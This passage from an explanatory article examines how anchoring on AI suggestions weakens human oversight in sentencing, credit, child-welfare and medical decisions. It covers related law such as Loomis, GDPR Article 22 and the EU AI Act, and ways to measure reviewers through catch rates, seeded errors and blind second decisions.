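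| Evidence without a verdict | Participants in two experiments | No verdict to follow; better decisions in one experiment, no significant gain in the other | No verdict to follow | No longer in one experiment |
| Suggestion shown only in selected cases | Not tested directly in these studies | Would prevent harm where the program stays silent | Would lose help where the program stays silent | Probably less to read |

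## What anchoring means for claims of human oversight

Better screens and longer pauses can reduce how many wrong AI suggestions people accept, but reviewers in these studies still accepted many. Yet laws and official policies often treat a human in the loop as a safeguard, on the grounds that the person making the final decision will catch the AI's errors and remain responsible for the decision.

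To catch an AI's error, a reviewer must have information that reveals it, look at that information, believe it over the AI's output, and have the time and authority to depart from that output. If each of these four conditions held in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, independently of the others, reviewers would catch only about 41% of its errors. Anchoring makes reviewers less likely to look for information that reveals an error, or to believe it over the AI's output.

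A law can assign responsibility for a decision. A judge is responsible for a sentence however strongly a risk score influenced it, but if the judge had no fair chance of noticing that the score was wrong, that responsibility only determines who is blamed.

### Where the law relies on a human decision

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a COMPAS score at sentencing, provided it was not the deciding factor, even though the company kept secret how the score was calculated. The court also required written warnings about the tool's limits and expected judges to use their discretion in weighing each defendant's score.

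That condition offers weak protection because a score can change a sentence without being the deciding factor. Suppose a judge would have given 24 months but gives 30 after seeing a high score. The crime and the criminal record may support either sentence, so the judge can honestly cite them as the reasons for 30 months. The warnings are weak protection too, since they did not change bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment.

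A protection in European privacy law also depends on whether a person makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when they have consented. Read literally, the word "solely" would let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output.

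The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that, under the ruling, a loan decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on the score, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, how much an AI suggestion influences a decision is a legal question. To answer it, a bank would have to compare the decisions of employees who saw the score with those of employees who did not.

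### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in education and the courts. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The supplier must enable them to understand the system's limits, to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output (which the Act calls automation bias), and to disregard or override that output in any situation.

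Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as education and justice | From 2 December 2027 |
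| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the promised standards has appeared, covering quality management. Suppliers therefore have no official standard for effective oversight.

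Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, given how little warnings helped in the older anchoring experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that suppliers will meet the awareness requirement with just a notice that automation bias exists, but they argue that the law demands more because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that the supplier has the duty to raise awareness, while the organisation using the system controls reviewers' workload and training, which also affect over-reliance.

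Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not automation neglect. Laux and Ruschemeier think this could encourage suppliers to make reviewers doubt the system's outputs too much. A hospital that rejected correct AI readings more often as a result could harm patients while appearing to take oversight seriously.

The rule will also be hard to enforce. A single decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful reviewer may also agree with a wrong output. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the records, such as a reviewer approving a file every few seconds.

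### How a reviewer can make a flawed tool acceptable

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials are free to disagree with the machine, and others require meaningful human involvement.

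Green finds that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools acceptable. A government agency would struggle to defend a secret, error-prone program that set sentences by itself, but it can present the same program as advice to a judge. The agency then has less reason to fix the program or to ask whether to use one at all. If a decision turns out badly, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved it.

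*Loomis* fits Green's argument, because the judge's discretion helped make a secret calculation acceptable. The promise of oversight causes harm if the agency would otherwise have dropped a bad tool. Green's objection is weaker if the agency would otherwise have used the tool with no review, or if the tool improves decisions even when reviewers miss its errors.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human review. The public would then have to be able to examine and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

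A study of public opinion supports Green's point about acceptability. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People tend to see a machine's decision as less fair than a human judge's. This gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the person barely scrutinized the recommendation. Among Black liberals, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

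Public acceptance is poor evidence that human review works. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants cared that there was a reviewer but were insensitive to how thoroughly the reviewer checked. Token oversight can therefore make a badly flawed system seem legitimate, a danger the researchers call "human-washing". The experiments measured perceived fairness, so they do not show that real reviewers fail to catch errors.

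### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Some of the best field evidence for keeping reviewers comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report, and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

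The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of real values, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score. The researchers later calculated what each score should have been. Most of the errors were small, but they let the researchers see how professionals handled wrong scores in real cases.

The workers did not ignore the tool, since their decisions followed the corrected scores more closely after it arrived than before. But they followed it less when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, compared with 57% of those that should not have had a flag. The difference was larger when the fault had made a score too low, as the approximate figures for reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 show:

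| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Reports investigated | Investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Other reports | About 30% | 15% |

The workers seem to have recognized many of the reports that deserved a higher score, and the investigators' findings support their choices. The last column covers only families that workers chose to investigate, so it cannot show how many serious cases they missed.

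Workers still investigated more than half of the reports that were wrongly flagged, which is less reassuring. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data in a later paper with the same main title and found a slight tendency toward automation bias in these cases. They estimated that a wrong flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation compared with similar reports, though the plausible range ran from no increase to about a fourfold increase. The odds that such an investigation led to services or reopened an old case were about three quarters lower. Anchoring may not be the only cause, since some workers may have investigated to avoid asking a supervisor for approval.

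The fault also did not affect reports at random. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for correctly scored reports with the same true score. If workers had only corrected for the fault, the odds would have been the same in both groups. The reports with scores that were too low were probably more serious in ways the true score missed, which would have made them easier to recognize as serious.

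De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons why the workers did well, although they could not test these explanations. The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records themselves, which still had the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who has always worked with a score, may be less able to decide without one.

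This suggests that reviewers are most useful for catching errors that don't affect the evidence they see themselves. A missing database value misleads the tool but not a worker who reads the original record, while a blurred X-ray can mislead both the AI and the radiologist.

Reviewers can also reduce harm that isn't caused by a software fault. Fogliato and colleagues found that racial and economic disparities in investigations were substantially smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the tool alone.

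However, the workers seem to have compensated for the fault in individual cases without identifying it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score, although this might also have discouraged them from checking the records. An agency could look for faults itself by tracking where overrides suddenly become more common.

### Catch rates instead of override rates

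Organisations can measure whether their reviewers make an AI system safer. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect. But frequent overrides, like those by judges in Virginia, do not show that the changes were improvements. The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct, is more useful.

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. Reviewers override 40 of its answers. They are right to do so in 15 cases, which is a catch rate of 15/50, or 30%. In the other 25, they replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The number of errors after review is

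50 − 15 + 25 = 60

The reviewers have caught almost a third of the AI's errors and still left 10 more errors than if nobody had checked its answers. The override rate, 4%, would be the same for much better or much worse reviewers:

| Overrides | Errors caught | Catch rate | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 35 | 80 |
| 40 | 15 | 30% | 25 | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 40% | 20 | 50 |
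| 40 | 35 | 70% | 5 | 20 |

On a yes-or-no question, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewers with a 30% catch rate also change 25 of the AI's 950 correct answers, or 2.6%, to wrong ones. At those rates, they would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 8% of cases. As an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to get wrong, so review that once reduced errors can start to add them.

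Counting errors also gives every mistake equal weight. The review would be worthwhile despite the 60 errors if each error the reviewers caught would have done more than 1.7 times as much harm as each one they introduced. A breast screening programme might accept this trade-off, because missing a cancer is usually worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test.

For marks and other numbers, the organisation has to decide how close the final answer must be to the correct one to count as catching the error. Counting any change is too low a standard, since the Greek teachers moved away from a wrong mark but on average left roughly half of the error in place.

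### Using seeded errors

To calculate a catch rate, an organisation has to know when the AI was wrong, which it often learns late or never. It can solve this problem with seeded errors, which are mistakes it plants deliberately. A hospital can take old scans with confirmed diagnoses, attach wrong AI readings to some and correct readings to others, and mix them into the radiologists' ordinary work. It can then count how many of the wrong readings the radiologists catch and how many of the correct ones they wrongly change. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

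When testing whether reviewers catch an AI's errors, it is safer to reuse the AI's past mistakes, as Taib and colleagues did with cancers that Lunit had missed, than to attach wrong readings to random scans. An AI's own errors tend to occur in unclear images that also confuse radiologists, so wrong readings on random scans are probably easier to catch and would make the reviewers look better than they are.

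A test should also include errors in both directions. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues of mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but went along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A test with only harsh errors would have made the judges' review look much better than it was.

Seeded errors must not affect real people. A hospital that uses old scans can remove each test case as soon as the radiologist has signed the report. A court cannot put a false risk score in a real defendant's file, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it ethically unfeasible to run a randomized trial of wrong scores in child welfare. Courts could instead use closed cases or study accidental faults. To study accidental faults, they would need to record the score each judge saw and keep the data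 needed to recalculate it.

### Adding blind second decisions

If reviewers catch only 30% of an AI's errors, they may have missed the rest because they saw its output, or they might have made the same mistakes alone. To find out, an organisation can have a second professional decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision.

Suppose a hospital does this with 400 scans, and the two decisions differ on 60. A panel judges those 60 without knowing which decision came from the radiologist who had seen the AI's reading. If the panel agrees with that radiologist on 42 scans and with the one who had not seen it on 18, AI help has probably improved the decisions overall, even if it also caused some of the 18 errors. The reverse result would suggest that the hospital's radiologists do better without the AI.

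The hospital can also use the blind decisions to estimate the AI's influence, by checking how much more often radiologists agree with the AI when they have seen its reading. The Dane County researchers did the same for the risk score.

Having professionals decide cases without seeing the AI's suggestion takes time, but only a sample of cases is needed. Asking for their judgment before showing them the AI's takes less time but gives a less reliable comparison.

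### How many errors a test needs

Tests with few seeded errors give very uncertain estimates of the catch rate. The table shows how the plausible range narrows as the number of seeded errors grows, assuming reviewers catch 30% of them in every test.

| Seeded errors | Errors caught | Plausible range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 320 | 96 | 25% to 35% |

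If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a hospital would need to establish the right answer in about 6,400 cases to find 320 natural errors. This is a strong practical reason to insert errors deliberately instead.

Reviewers who catch all 20 errors in a test might still miss one in seven in the long run. To support a claim that they catch at least 99% of errors, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

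The overall effect of review is uncertain too. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewers added 10 errors, but the plausible range is from about 2 fewer errors to 22 more. The organisation could not yet conclude that review was doing harm, but it would have no evidence that review was helping.

These ranges also assume that each error is a separate test of the reviewers. If one radiologist handles half of the test cases and accepts almost everything, 320 errors provide much less information about the department than the table suggests. The hospital should spread the errors across many radiologists and shifts.

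### Reviewers who know about the test

Reviewers may check more carefully when they know somebody is testing them, so an announced test may show much better work than they usually do. Workload also matters. The University of Michigan's public policy school reports that Green made this point in the *Financial Times*, describing human overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases (Ford School, 2025). A reviewer who catches most errors in a quiet test session may miss them at the end of a long shift.

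A hospital could tell its radiologists that seeded errors will appear throughout the year without revealing when. This would not require deception, and any extra care the radiologists took would benefit real patients for as long as the testing continued. The hospital could also compare how long they spend on each scan before and after the announcement to see how much their behaviour has changed.

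But seeding also changes how often the AI appears to be wrong. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the hospital seeds errors in another 4%, radiologists will see about five times as many errors as before. They may reasonably trust the AI less, and so catch more errors but also reject more correct readings. Seeding errors in only a small share of cases avoids most of this problem, although the test then takes longer.

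Penalties can distort the results further. If radiologists face criticism for missing a seeded error but not for rejecting a correct reading, their safest choice is to reject anything doubtful. The catch rate would rise, but patients would have more unnecessary tests.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

A catch rate can be measured only where there is a right answer, and many judgments do not have one. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the outcome of a legal procedure can be assessed only through another legal procedure. In a hiring example they discuss, an AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the supplier's 80% minimum for fairness. One reviewer might call this an error, while another might reasonably think that a difference of one person proves little.

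Even though a prison sentence has no single right length, some errors in sentencing can be checked, such as a wrong count of the defendant's previous convictions. A test file could include a risk score calculated from the wrong count, to see whether the judge notices. The fault in Allegheny County produced errors of this kind.

Essays allow a looser test. Suppose several teachers mark an essay without AI and give it between 11 and 15 out of 20. A suggested mark can then count as an error only if it falls outside that range, as a 19 would. Teachers who accept the 19 have failed to catch the error.

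Another option is to give judges the same closed case with a high or low risk score assigned at random, which measures the score's influence without having to decide whether the judge or the score is right. If judges who see the high score choose sentences six months longer on average than those who see the low one, a wrong score can add months to a sentence despite the judge's review.
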